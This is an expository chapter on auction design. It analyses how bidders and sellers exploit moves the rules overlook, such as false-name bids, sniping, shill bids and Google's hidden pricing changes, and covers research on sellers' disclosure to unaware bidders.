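Dan offers less for a boat because he suspects that the listing leaves something out. A designer would rather bidders didn't have to make such guesses, at least about their rivals. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would progress by relying on less and less common knowledge. Auction designers usually respond by choosing rules that make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. Under second-price rules, for example, bidder 1 bid correctly without having thought of bidder 3.

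Wilson made an exception for the trading rules, which he presumed everybody does know. But a proof that truthful bidding is dominant compares it only with the other moves on the analyst's list. A participant who finds a move missing from that list may do better by using it, often at the expense of people who never thought of it. Such moves are easy to make on the internet. A bidder can open a second account or use software to bid in the last second. Sellers can bid on their own goods, and the company running the site can change how it calculates prices.

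### Bidding under two names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several objects. Bidders state a value for each object and each combination of objects, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the total value the others could have had without her, minus the total value they get with her there. With a single object, this is the highest losing bid. Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy as long as each bidder can bid under only one name.

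Suppose Nora values two objects at 6 and 5, so the pair is worth 11 to her. Her only rival, Omar, values the pair at 8 but has no use for either object alone. If both bid truthfully, Nora wins both objects and pays 8, because Omar would have gained 8 without her and now gets nothing.

Suppose that Nora opens a second account. She bids 6 for the first object from one account and 5 for the second object from the other. She still wins both, since her bids total 11, which is more than 8. Without the first account, the other accounts could have had a total value of 8 at best. With it, they get 5, the second account's bid. Nora therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3 from the first account and, by the same reasoning, 8 − 6 = 2 from the second.

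| How Nora bids | First object | Second object | Total payment | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name, truthfully | – | – | 8 | 3 |
| Two names, 6 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Two names, 8 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

In the last row, the bid under each name is so high that the bid under the other appears to cost nobody anything. This is riskier, because if a third bidder offered 7 for the first object alone, Nora would pay 7 for something worth 6 to her. But if Omar is the only rival, a bidder who valued the objects at only 3 each could win both for nothing.

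In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) study false-name bids, which one person submits under several names. They point out that using a false name is easier than colluding with other bidders, since a new e-mail address costs almost nothing and a site can hardly tell who is behind it. They call an auction false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under one name is a dominant strategy even for people who have several names. They prove that no false-name-proof auction of several objects always gives the objects to the people who value them most.

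The proof uses three situations. In each, Omar wants only the pair, which he now values at 12.

1. One bidder values the first object at 10 and another values the second at 10. An efficient auction must give each of them one object, since 20 is more than 12. Either could have claimed a value only just above 2 and still won, and nobody pays more than the value she claims. So neither can pay more than about 2, or she would gain by understating her value.
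2. A single bidder values each object at 10. She must win both, and she can pay at most about 4, because otherwise she would pose as the two bidders in the first situation.
3. A single bidder values each object at 5. Omar should win, since 12 is more than 10. But if she claims to value each object at 10, the auction treats her as in the second situation. She gets both for about 4 and gains 6, so truthful bidding is not dominant.

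A designer therefore has to give up some efficiency. Selling everything as one lot in a second-price auction is safe, because extra names can only raise the price, but it wastes value when different people want different objects. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a false-name-proof protocol that uses reserve prices to decide whether to sell objects together or separately. It did better in simulations than always selling one lot, though it does not guarantee efficiency. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of *m* objects can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value, which is two thirds for two objects and one fifth for nine.

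In some markets, the VCG auction is safe from false names. Suppose the two objects are identical, and Omar values one at 4.5 and a second at 3.5 more. Nora values her first at 6 and her second at 5. Under one name, she wins both and pays 8. Under two names, she pays 4.5 for each object, or 9 in total. Extra names don't help here because Omar no longer needs both objects. Yokoo and colleagues show that the VCG auction is false-name-proof if bidders treat the objects as substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes them drop another. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder cannot gain from false names if her rivals, taken together, get less extra value from an object the more objects they already have. It is not enough for this to hold for each rival separately.

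Otherwise, the designer can check identities, for instance by allowing one account per verified bank account. The seller has the most reason to insist on this, because a seller who has never thought of false names expects 8 from the sale and gets 5, or nothing. If Omar has only one name, he loses nothing by being unaware of false names, since truthful bidding remains his best choice whoever is behind the other accounts.

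### Bidding in the last seconds

On eBay, a bidder can enter the most she is willing to pay, and the site bids for her, raising the price only as much as needed to keep her in the lead. This resembles a second-price auction, so it should not matter when she enters her maximum. In practice, many people wait until the end of the auction to bid, which is called sniping.

In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), Roth and Ockenfels compared eBay's auctions with Amazon's, which were similar but ended differently. An eBay auction stopped at a fixed time. An Amazon auction that received a bid in its last ten minutes continued until ten minutes had passed without another bid. More than half of the eBay auctions received bids in the last ten minutes, and over 10 percent did in the last ten seconds. Only 11 percent of the Amazon auctions ran past their scheduled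 end.

One reason to bid late is that some people use eBay as if it were a traditional open auction. Suppose a bidder who values a clock at 10 bids just enough to take the lead, which puts the price at 3, and plans to raise his bid if someone outbids him. If a rival who values the clock at 8 bids 8 on the first day, she prompts him to keep raising his bid until he wins. If she bids 8 five seconds before the end, he has no time to respond, and she wins at a little over 3.

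Waiting can also pay when everyone understands the site. Ockenfels and Roth (2001), in *Late and Multiple Bidding in Second Price Internet Auctions*, study auctions in which a very late bid sometimes fails to register. Suppose two bidders both value an object at 10, the price starts at 1, and a late bid gets through 80 percent of the time. If both bid early, the price rises to 10 and neither gains anything. If both wait, each has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of being the only one whose bid arrives, and then wins at 1. That is worth 0.16 × 9 = 1.44 on average. Neither wants to bid early, because the other would see the bid and respond with an early one. The seller's average income falls from 10 to

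0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 1 = 6.72.

These bidders cooperate against the seller without communicating. Amazon's ending rule removed this opportunity because any bid late enough to surprise a rival also gave the rival more time to respond.

Roth and Ockenfels also found that more experienced bidders bid late more often on eBay and less often on Amazon. The eBay result is what we would expect if newcomers had not thought of waiting and later learned to do it. However, people who bid late may also win more and stay on eBay longer, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. Late bidding on eBay was also more common for antiques than for computers. An expert who bids early on an antique signals to other bidders that it is probably genuine, so she has a reason to wait even if her rivals make no mistakes.

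### Sellers who bid on their own goods

A shill bid is a bid that the seller makes, directly or through a friend, to raise the price. In a sealed second-price auction with private values, a shill who does not know the other bids is one more rival, so bidding one's true value is still a dominant strategy. The shill bid then works like a hidden reserve price, and the seller keeps the object if it wins.

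On a site that shows the current price, the shill can also find the leading bidder's maximum. Suppose the leading bidder has entered a maximum of 50, and the site sets the price 1 above the next-highest bid, up to that maximum. The shill bids 45, and the price moves to 46. The shill then bids 49.50, and the price moves to 50 instead of 50.50. The seller can infer that 50 is the bidder's limit, so the shill stops. The bidder wins at the highest price she was willing to pay, although there may have been no genuine rival.

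When a bidder faces a shill, bidding her true value is no longer clearly best, because the shill's bids depend on hers. Sniping, or bidding at the last moment, protects her because it leaves the shill no time to find her limit. Shill bids do further harm if the object has a common value, because other bidders treat them as evidence that somebody knowledgeable likes it.

It is hard to measure how often sellers do this, because a successful shill bid looks like any other losing bid. In 2009, Joseph Engelberg and Jared Williams described the tactic of stopping at the limit and estimated that a little over 1 percent of the eBay bids they examined were of this kind. Such an estimate relies on bidding patterns to distinguish shills from impatient buyers, so it misses sellers who use other patterns.

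### Auctions in which the seller can cheat unseen

In a sealed second-price auction, a dishonest seller can overcharge the winner without using a second account. Suppose the two bids are 0.90 and 0.50. The winner should pay 0.50, but she sees only her own bid. If the seller asks for 0.89, she cannot tell that nobody bid that much.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction credible if the seller cannot gain by breaking its rules in ways that no bidder could detect. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) explains that a bidder cannot detect a change if everything he observes fits the rules for some values that his opponents might have had. The second-price auction is not credible because the seller can raise the price by claiming a false rival bid just below the winner's, and the winner cannot rule out that such a bid was made. *Credibility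 in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) repeats an example from Akbarpour and Li, in which an auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer who trusted him the full amount of his high mail bids.

The same paper notes that bidders who suspect cheating may stay away or change their bids. We can work out how much they would change them. Take two bidders with values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the seller charges the winner her full bid with probability *s* and the correct price otherwise. If both bid the fraction *k* of their values, a bidder with value *v* who bids as if her value were *x* expects to earn

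*vx* − *skx*² − (1 − *s*)*kx*²/2.

In equilibrium, this must be highest at *x* = *v*, which gives *k* = 1/(1 + *s*). If the seller cheats a quarter of the time, bidders offer 80 percent of their values.

| Seller cheats | Seller's average income if bidders allow for it | Seller's average income if it never occurs to them |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.333 | 0.417 |
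| Always | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Cheating earns the seller nothing on average if bidders know how often it happens, so all the profit from cheating comes from bidders who do not expect it.

A designer can instead choose a credible format. A first-price auction without a reserve price is credible because the winner knows exactly what she owes and the highest bidder pays the most. But *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that its credibility relies on the bidder refusing to pay more than she bid. Suppose a buyer who values a painting at 0.90 bids 0.45 and wins, and the seller then asks for 0.60. She would still gain 0.30 by paying, so her refusal may not be believable. A site can prevent such demands by collecting the winning bid automatically.

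An open ascending auction, in which bidders drop out as the price rises, keeps truthful bidding dominant and can also be credible. The seller could pretend that a rival was still bidding after the last one had quit, but then the real bidder might quit too. Suppose values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the last rival quits at 0.30. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.30 to 1. Selling now brings 0.30, while pretending until the price reaches 0.50 brings 0.50 with probability 0.5/0.7, an average of 0.36, so the seller gains by cheating. If the last rival quits at 0.60, pretending until 0.70 brings an average of only 0.53, so the seller does better to stop. A reserve price of 0.50 removes exactly the cases in which cheating is profitable. Akbarpour and Li show more generally that, of the auctions that earn the seller the most, only the ascending one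 is credible and makes truthful bidding dominant.

An auction's credibility can conflict with its bidders' privacy. A second-price auction needs the second-highest value but not the lower ones, which losing bidders may want to keep secret for later auctions or negotiations. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that hiding the lower values from the seller allows the seller to raise the winner's payment without detection. They consider a price that falls until enough bidders have accepted it. If one bidder accepts at 0.90, the seller can wait until 0.80 and falsely announce that a second has accepted. An ascending auction can prevent this, but only by revealing how much each loser was willing to pay.

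Credible auctions can also allow secret deals between the seller and one bidder. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) calls an auction strongly credible if no such deal can benefit both without being detected. It argues that the ascending auction with the best reserve price is strongly credible, but that a first-price auction may not be, even if the seller publicly announces the permitted bids. This favours the ascending format for internet sales, though a designer who follows eBay's version must still deal with sniping.

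### Changes that advertisers could not see at Google

The company that runs an auction site can alter the outcome without bidding or breaking a published rule. Two US cases against Google concern such auctions. In one, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. He found that Google had raised advertising prices by adjusting features of its auction that the company called "pricing knobs". Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal changes in auction prices.

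One of these adjustments, called squashing, narrowed the gap between advertisers' predicted click rates. As in Bing's auction, an advertiser pays just enough per click to keep her position, and predicted click rates count towards that position. Suppose the leader has a predicted click rate of 10 percent, and the runner-up has a rate of 5 percent and bids 2.00. The leader pays

2.00 × 5/10 = 1.00.

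If Google credits the runner-up with 6 percent instead, the leader pays 1.20, although nobody has changed a bid. The leader cannot find the cause in her own records, and to her the change looks exactly like a rise in the runner-up's bid from 2.00 to 2.40. If she knows that Google adjusts the scores, she lacks only the size of the adjustment and can give it a range of likely values, but if she has never thought of it, she will look for a stronger competitor.

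The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its search advertising auctions. Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google asked the court in October 2026 to overturn the verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* says that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

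The second case concerns the auctions that fill advertising space on other companies' websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to the software that publishers use to manage their space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) describes three of the policies that strengthened Google's position. First Look let AdX buy space before rival exchanges could compete for it. Last Look let AdX see the best rival offer before making its own. Unified Pricing Rules prevented publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other buyers.

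A simplified version of Last Look shows who loses from such a policy. Two advertisers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first bids through a rival exchange and pays her bid if she wins. The second bids through AdX, sees her bid, and can win by offering slightly more. He does so whenever his value is above her bid, so her bid of *b* wins with probability *b*. If her value is *v*, she maximizes (*v* − *b*) × *b* by bidding *v*/2, as in an ordinary first-price auction against one rival.

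| Average per auction | Neither sees the other's bid | The second has a last look |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's income | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| First advertiser's profit | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Second advertiser's profit | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Value of the space to the winner | 0.667 | 0.625 |

In this example, the first advertiser would not change her bid if she found out about the last look. She would learn that she wins half as often as she thought and that she should move her business to AdX. A designer who looked only for mistaken bids would miss the harm. The publisher loses a quarter of its income, even if it has a record of every bid it received.

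On September 2, 2026, the judge refused the government's request to make Google sell AdX and declined to make it publish the code for its auction logic (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The court prohibited Google from favouring itself in its bidding and ordered it to share data and connect its products with those of competitors (Department of Justice, 2026). During the case, Google also agreed to disclose how its advertising auctions work. Google is appealing, and in October publishers suing it in New York asked a judge not to postpone their trial because of the appeal (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

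Disclosure helps advertisers who already wonder how the auction works more than those who have never thought to ask, because a notice about scoring means nothing to an advertiser until she connects it with her own bill. Publishing an estimate of how much each change raises the average price would reach more people.

### When the site bids for the advertiser

Many advertisers now give the platform's software a budget or a goal, and it bids for them in each auction. The software handles some moves that they might otherwise overlook, such as bidding late. Delegating bids also changes the effect of reporting truthfully.

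Suppose a sale is worth 10 to an advertiser. She sets bidding software to win as many sales as it can while keeping the average advertising cost per sale at 10 or less. One sale is available for 4 and another for 14, each in a second-price auction. The average is 9, so the software buys both, and she earns 20 − 18 = 2. If she had bid 10 in each auction herself, she would have bought only the first and earned 6. The software treats 10 as the most she would pay on average, though she may think it is the most she would pay for any one sale. Bidding her value is a dominant strategy in each auction separately, but entering it as her target is a mistake when the software bids across both.

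The average also hides price changes. If the platform raises the price of the first sale from 4 to 6, the software still buys both sales, and the advertiser's report shows an average of 10. This meets her target but leaves her no profit. With a target of 8, the software would buy only the first sale, and she would see the same rise as a 50 percent increase in the average.

The auction is also less credible when one platform runs both it and the bidding software, because the platform knows each advertiser's limit before the auction starts. A shill on eBay has to discover that limit bid by bid. The platform can also favour its own exchange when it bids for its customers on other exchanges. In the Virginia case, the Department of Justice says, Google promised that its AdWords tool would not bid in a discriminatory way that harmed advertisers and publishers. An advertiser can test for such problems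 by setting the same goal with two independent tools, or by switching the software off in randomly chosen regions and comparing sales.

### A checklist of moves

1. List everyone who can affect the result, including the seller's friends, the site, its bidding software and the service that handles payment.
2. For each of them, write down what they can do before the auction opens, while it runs and after it closes. Ask in particular whether they can use extra names, choose when to act, see others' bids, change the price calculation or refuse to complete the sale.
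3. Add each move to the game and work out the best bid again. If it stays the same, bidders can overlook the move without bidding wrongly, but check whether they still want to take part.
4. For the moves that matter, find out whether bidders lack information or are unaware. People who lack information ask for figures and look for protection. People who are unaware explain the results in some other way, usually by strong competition.
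5. Where possible, change the rules so that the move no longer pays. This protects both groups, whereas publishing figures mainly helps people who already know what the figures are about.

| Move | A bidder who lacks information | An unaware bidder | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several names | Does not know how many people are behind the accounts | Takes every account for a different person | Verify identities or sell one lot |
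| Last-second bids | Does not know whether one is coming | Expects to have time to reply | Extend the auction after a late bid |
| Shill bids | Cannot tell which rivals are genuine | Takes every bid for real demand | Verify identities and allow open reserve prices |
| False second price | Cannot check the price | Never doubts the price | Use an ascending or first-price auction |
| Higher demand after the sale | Does not know whether the seller will try it | Thinks the bid settles the price | Collect the winning bid automatically |
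| Adjusted scores | Does not know the size of the adjustment | Blames stronger rivals | Publish each change and its effect on prices |
| Last look | Does not know who sees the bids | Thinks that everyone bids blind | Show bids to everyone or to nobody |
| Software that aims at an average | Does not know what each purchase cost | Thinks the target is a maximum | Report the most expensive purchases |

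## Deciding what to tell bidders about the object

A site can publish all its rules and still leave bidders with the wrong idea of what is for sale. Sellers usually know the object better than bidders do, and they choose which of its features to mention. In the house auction, a seller who knew that the neighbour might have a right of way could tell all the bidders, tell some of them, or say nothing and let Cara bid 100.

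Li and Schipper (2024), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, work out when a seller profits from telling bidders about a feature of the object. They distinguish mentioning a feature from informing bidders about it. "The neighbour may or may not have a right of way" is true of every house, so it contains no information, but a bidder who reads it can no longer be unaware of rights of way. "The neighbour probably has a right of way" does both, since a seller cannot inform bidders about a feature without mentioning it.

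The distinction matters on advertising platforms, one of the paper's applications. A platform collects many kinds of data about each user, and advertisers may never have thought of some of them. We can picture the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each kind of data. Privacy law may stop the platform from showing advertisers what is in a column, but the platform can still tell them that the column exists.

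### Entry fees and the unawareness rent

In Li and Schipper's model, a bidder's value for the object is the sum of what its features are worth to that bidder. The worth of each feature is independent across features and bidders, so values are private. A bidder who is unaware of a feature leaves it out of the sum. Suppose the building is worth 70 to Cara, the garden 30, and the possible right of way −5 on average. If she is unaware of the right of way, she values the object at 100 instead of 95.

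She also assumes that nobody else counts the missing term. Apart from this, Li and Schipper's bidders are right about what their rivals have in mind, which keeps the effects of unawareness separate from those of false beliefs. The sale then has three steps:

1. The seller privately tells each bidder about some features and promises that he will learn what they are worth to him before he bids.
2. She charges each bidder an entry fee and excludes anyone who does not pay.
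3. The bidders learn their values and bid in a second-price auction.

The harm comes from the fee in step 2, not the bidding in step 3, as it did for the second-price bidder who had overlooked a rival. A bidder will pay at most the profit he expects from the auction to enter it, and that expected profit depends on how he thinks his rivals will bid.

Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the highest and second-highest of the values that the bidders have in mind. Let *e*ᵢ be the profit that bidder *i* expects, which the seller charges as his fee, and let *t*ᵢ be the profit that someone aware of every feature would predict for him, still using the value he has in mind. Only one bidder wins, and his profit is *V*₁ − *V*₂, so the true profits *t*ᵢ add up to the average of *V*₁ minus the average of *V*₂. The seller receives the second-highest value and all the fees:

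income = average of *V*₂ + sum of *e*ᵢ = average of *V*₁ + sum of (*e*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ).

Each difference *e*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ is an unawareness rent, the extra entry-fee income that the seller gets because a bidder misjudges his chance of winning and the price. A bidder who is aware of everything yields no rent. There is also no rent if all the bidders are aware of the same features, even if they have all missed some, because then nobody misjudges the others' bids. The seller then earns the expected highest value, a result that Li and Schipper take from Nora Szech's 2011 work on fully aware bidders. She can collect this much only because bidders pay the entry fees before they know their own values.

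### Telling one bidder or both

Suppose two bidders' basic values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a further feature of the object adds 0.5 to each bidder's value. For *c* between 0 and 1, the average amount by which the first bidder's basic value exceeds the second's plus *c*, counting zero when it does not, is (1 − *c*)³/6.

If the seller tells nobody, each bidder expects a profit of 1/6 and pays that as a fee. The price averages 1/3, so with the two fees she earns 2/3. If she tells both, the price rises by 0.5, the fees stay the same, and she earns 7/6.

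If the seller tells only bidder 1 about the feature, bidder 2 wins only when his basic value is more than 0.5 above bidder 1's, so his true expected profit is 0.5³/6 = 1/48. But he has never thought of the feature and believes he is in an ordinary two-bidder auction, so he still pays 1/6. The rent is 1/6 − 1/48 = 7/48. Bidder 1's value is 1/2 higher than bidder 2's on average, so his expected profit is 1/2 + 1/48 = 25/48. The highest value averages 1/2 + 25/48 = 49/48, and the seller earns this plus the rent, 49/48 + 7/48 = 7/6.

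| Average | Nobody told | Only bidder 1 told | Both told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value in a bidder's mind | 0.667 | 1.021 | 1.167 |
| Unawareness rent | 0 | 0.146 | 0 |
| Seller's income with entry fees | 0.667 | 1.167 | 1.167 |
| Seller's income without entry fees | 0.333 | 0.479 | 0.833 |

When only his rival knows about the feature, bidder 2 loses 1/12 on average after paying his fee, even though he wins one auction in eight and then discovers the feature, which is worth 0.5.

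The seller earns the same from telling one bidder about the feature as from telling both. Let *a* be bidder 1's value and *b* bidder 2's. Bidder 1's profit is *a* − *b* if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the price is the smaller of *a* and *b*, so profit and price always add up to *a*. The seller therefore earns bidder 1's average value, which is 1, plus whatever bidder 2 pays to enter. Bidder 2 pays 1/6 whether or not he has heard of the feature, because it adds the same amount to both values.

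Li and Schipper rule out features of constant worth, so this example is a limiting case of their model. If the feature's worth varied around 0.5, telling one bidder would still bring 7/6, and telling both would bring slightly more. In their own example, the basic value lies between 0 and 5 and the feature adds between 0 and 2. Telling one bidder raises the seller's income from 3.33 to 4.33, of which 0.38 is rent, and telling both would raise it to 4.39.

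They prove that if all bidders are aware of the same features and another feature has a positive average value for some bidder, the seller gains by telling that bidder about it. The highest value rises, and the bidders who remain unaware of the feature start to yield rents.

Telling one more bidder raises the highest value again and makes the bidders who are still unaware overestimate their chances by even more. But the seller loses the rent from the bidder she has just told, and this loss can outweigh both gains. Suppose the feature is worth 0.5 to bidder 1 but only 0.1 to bidder 2. If bidder 2 hears about it, he realizes that it puts him 0.4 behind bidder 1 and will pay only 0.6³/6 = 0.036 to enter. The seller's income falls from 1.167 to 1.036, so she keeps him unaware of the feature even though it would make the object more attractive to him.

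This argument requires entry fees, and eBay does not charge people to bid. Without fees, a seller does much better by telling both bidders, because the price depends on the second-highest value (see the last row of the table). The rent matters more where bidders pay for access, such as through a subscription or registration charge.

### Unwelcome features

Li and Schipper also ask whether a seller should ever mention a feature that lowers values on average. In their example, two bidders have basic values between 0 and 5, and the feature is worth anything from −6 to 5 to each of them, with an average of −0.5. If the seller tells one bidder about the feature and he learns what it is worth to him, the expected highest valuation rises from 3.33 to 3.83. The informed bidder wins more often when he likes the feature, and the other bidder can win when he doesn't.

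The seller's income rises by less than this, because the rent is negative. The bidder who was not told pays a fee of 0.83, although his true expected profit is 1.17, since he does not realize that his rival will often drop out. If nobody bids below zero, the seller earns 3.48. She would earn 4.13 by telling both. (If a bidder who disliked the object had to submit a negative bid, as the formula allows, the price could be negative too, and telling one bidder would cut her income to 2.83.)

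Many sellers can only speak to all bidders at once. If such a seller tells bidders that a feature exists but gives them no information about it, every bidder's value shifts by the feature's average worth, so the same bidder wins. The seller's income changes by the same amount, so she mentions the feature only if its average worth is positive. This applies to a platform that is allowed to describe its data but not share it.

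The rule is more complicated when bidders learn what the feature is worth to them. In the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Li and Schipper stated that the seller stays silent exactly when the highest of the bidders' valuations of the feature is negative on average. Their September 2026 revision corrects this with an example. Two bidders have basic values between 0 and 100, and the feature has a one in ten chance of being worth 10 to a bidder and is otherwise worth −2. Its average value is −0.8, but the higher of two draws averages 0.28, so by the original rule the seller should announce it. Announcing it lowers her income from 66.67 to 65.99, because the basic values nearly always decide who wins, and the winner is therefore hardly more likely than the loser to like the feature.

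Under the corrected result, the seller stays silent about a feature if the highest valuation of it is negative on average, and she always discloses a feature whose average valuation is positive. Between these cases, her choice depends on how much the other features vary.

Once all the bidders are aware of the same features, a seller who charges entry fees does best to let them learn everything about those features. Suppose two people each value a rug at 12 if they like its colours and 8 if they don't, and each is independently as likely to like them as not. If they bid without seeing the colours, both value the rug at 10. If they see them, there is a 3/4 chance that at least one values it at 12, so the highest value averages 11, and the seller collects the gain through the fees. Without fees, showing the colours would earn her only the lower value, which averages 9, so she would rather show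 the rug in black and white and receive 10. Li and Schipper contrast their result with a 2004 model by Ganuza, in which there are no entry fees and sellers sometimes prefer to withhold information.

### A winner's curse with private values

A seller who must tell all bidders or none hides only features that lower the object's value on average, so the winner of her auction tends to be disappointed. Suppose all four bidders for the house are like Cara. Each bids 100, and the winner pays 100 for a house worth 95 on average. Each bidder's expected loss is the average reduction in value from the hidden feature times the chance of winning, here 5 × 1/4 = 1.25.

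Li and Schipper call this a winner's curse due to unawareness. A careful bidder for the crate of used phones could allow for the ordinary winner's curse in her bid, but Cara cannot do the same here, because her rivals' bids contain no clue about the right of way and she would not know what to look for.

Bidders might still reason that sellers have no incentive to mention bad news, and bid less for that reason, as Dan does. Li and Schipper point out that bidders would probably lower their bids by different amounts. The most optimistic bidder would then tend to win, and could still pay too much.

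### Why silence alarms only aware buyers

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers will disclose bad news even if no law requires it. Suppose a boat's hull has a certified rating that makes the boat worth 100, 90, 80 or 70, with equal probability. The seller knows the rating and can show or withhold the certificate but cannot forge it. If buyers paid the average of 85 for a boat without a certificate, sellers of boats worth 100 and 90 would show theirs. Buyers would then pay only 75 for the rest, so sellers of boats worth 80 would show theirs too. A missing certificate would then mean that the boat is worth 70. Economists call this unravelling, and it works because buyers take a missing certificate as a sign of a low rating.

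Every step requires buyers who know that ratings exist. A buyer who has never heard of them does not notice when one is missing. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models such a buyer by assuming that his beliefs do not change when the seller shows no rating. He still offers 85, so the sellers of boats worth 80 and 70 prefer not to show their ratings.

Real markets contain both aware and unaware buyers. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a single firm selling to both and find that it is less likely to disclose when a larger share of consumers is unaware. They also find that the firm discloses more if it can target its messages precisely, because it can then reassure aware consumers without alerting the others. This extra disclosure doesn't help the unaware consumers, who need it most.

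An auction gives a seller more reason to stay silent, because two unaware bidders are enough to set the price. Suppose a boat is worth 80. If the seller shows the certificate, she gets 80. If she doesn't, aware bidders assume the worst and bid 70, while unaware bidders bid 85. She then gets 85 if at least two bidders are unaware and 70 otherwise.

| Bidders | Chance that at least two are unaware | Average price if she stays silent |
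|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 73.9 |
| 10 | 62% | 79.4 |
| 11 | 68% | 80.2 |
| 20 | 93% | 84.0 |

With eleven or more bidders, the seller earns more by staying silent, even though four fifths of the bidders are suspicious. In a large internet auction, then, having mostly cautious bidders does not protect the unsuspecting ones.

### An experiment on disclosure

Several laboratory studies, including *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), have tested unravelling with participants who knew what the other side might be hiding. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) added a treatment in which buyers were unaware of one feature of the good.

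Participants played in pairs, one as the seller and one as the buyer. The good had a quality of 2 or 3, which only the seller knew. She sent a message that could be vague but not false, and the buyer then chose to buy one to four units. She earned 4 dollars per unit, and his payoff depended on choosing the right number. They played 15 rounds, with new partners and roles each time. The 16th round introduced a second feature, which took the form *a* or *b*. In one treatment, both players learned about it before the seller chose her message. In the other, the seller learned about it first, and the buyer learned about it only if her message mentioned it.

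When the good has quality 2 and feature *a*, the buyer's best choice is one unit, which gives him 14. If he has never heard of the feature, he thinks two units are best, but they give him only 8. The seller then earns 8 instead of 4, so she should not mention the feature to an unaware buyer. If the buyer is aware of the feature, her silence should make him suspect the worst and buy one unit.

Li and Schipper ran the experiment with 378 participants in California in 2016 and 2017 and 426 in Xi'an, China, in 2021 and 2022. The results below are for the interesting case, with all samples combined.

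| | Buyer aware from the start | Buyer unaware at first |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached the unravelling outcome | 53% | 27% |
| Sellers who mentioned the feature | 79% | 70% |
| Buyers who bought one unit | 63% | 29% |

The first row fits the theory. Li and Schipper's counts for it appear to include both members of every pair, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Counting each pair once gives 39 of 73 against 18 of 66. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in only about two of every thousand experiments.

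The other rows do not fit the prediction. Seventy percent of the sellers told unaware buyers about the feature, even though doing so cost the sellers money if the buyers understood it. This share was not significantly different from the share in the other treatment. Unravelling failed mainly because the buyers then chose badly. Li and Schipper conclude that sellers raised awareness naively and that the new information confused the buyers, who had to absorb a new payoff table just before deciding.

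Li and Schipper learned from talking to participants in China that some sellers had not read the instructions carefully. They then split the key paragraph into separate lines and added a reminder that sellers could stay silent. In the unawareness treatment, 11 of 13 sellers mentioned the feature before the change, and 20 of 32 did afterwards. A professional seller who has thought about it for longer might mention it even less often. The experiment cannot show what sellers would learn with practice, because a buyer who has heard of the feature once is no longer unaware of it in the next round.

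### Shipping charges on eBay

Bidders on eBay seem to overlook shipping charges even though they appear in the listing. In *Plus Shipping and Handling*, Hossain and Morgan (2006) sold matched pairs of music CDs and Xbox games with different shipping charges. A bidder who cares only about the total should lower her bid by one dollar for each dollar of shipping, so the total price should not depend on how the seller divides it. An earlier version, *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, describes the 80 auctions, which covered four copies each of ten CDs and ten games.

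| Lowest possible total | Opening bid and shipping in the first listing | Opening bid and shipping in the second listing | Pairs in which the listing with higher shipping earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4.00 and free | $0.01 and $3.99 | CDs 9 of 10, games 7 of 10 |
| $8 | $6.00 and $2.00 | $2.00 and $6.00 | CDs 4 of 8 sold, games 10 of 10 |

Among the CDs that sold at the lower minimum, those with the higher shipping charge brought in $1.79 more on average, or 21 percent. For games, the gain was $0.71 at the lower minimum and $4.11, or 11 percent, at the higher one. The higher shipping charge had no clear effect for CDs at the higher minimum, which was more than half the retail price. Listings with a low opening bid tended to attract more bidders and earlier bids.

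Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, followed this up with more field experiments and a natural experiment in online auctions. Raising the shipping charge increased revenue when the charge was hidden, and sellers with low charges did better to disclose them. Changes in the number of bidders did not explain these results. An earlier version of the paper reports that the way sellers split the price between the item and shipping stopped affecting revenue once they stated both parts. This counts against one explanation Hossain and Morgan had considered, that bidders keep separate mental accounts for the item and shipping, because reminding bidders of the charge should not merge the accounts.

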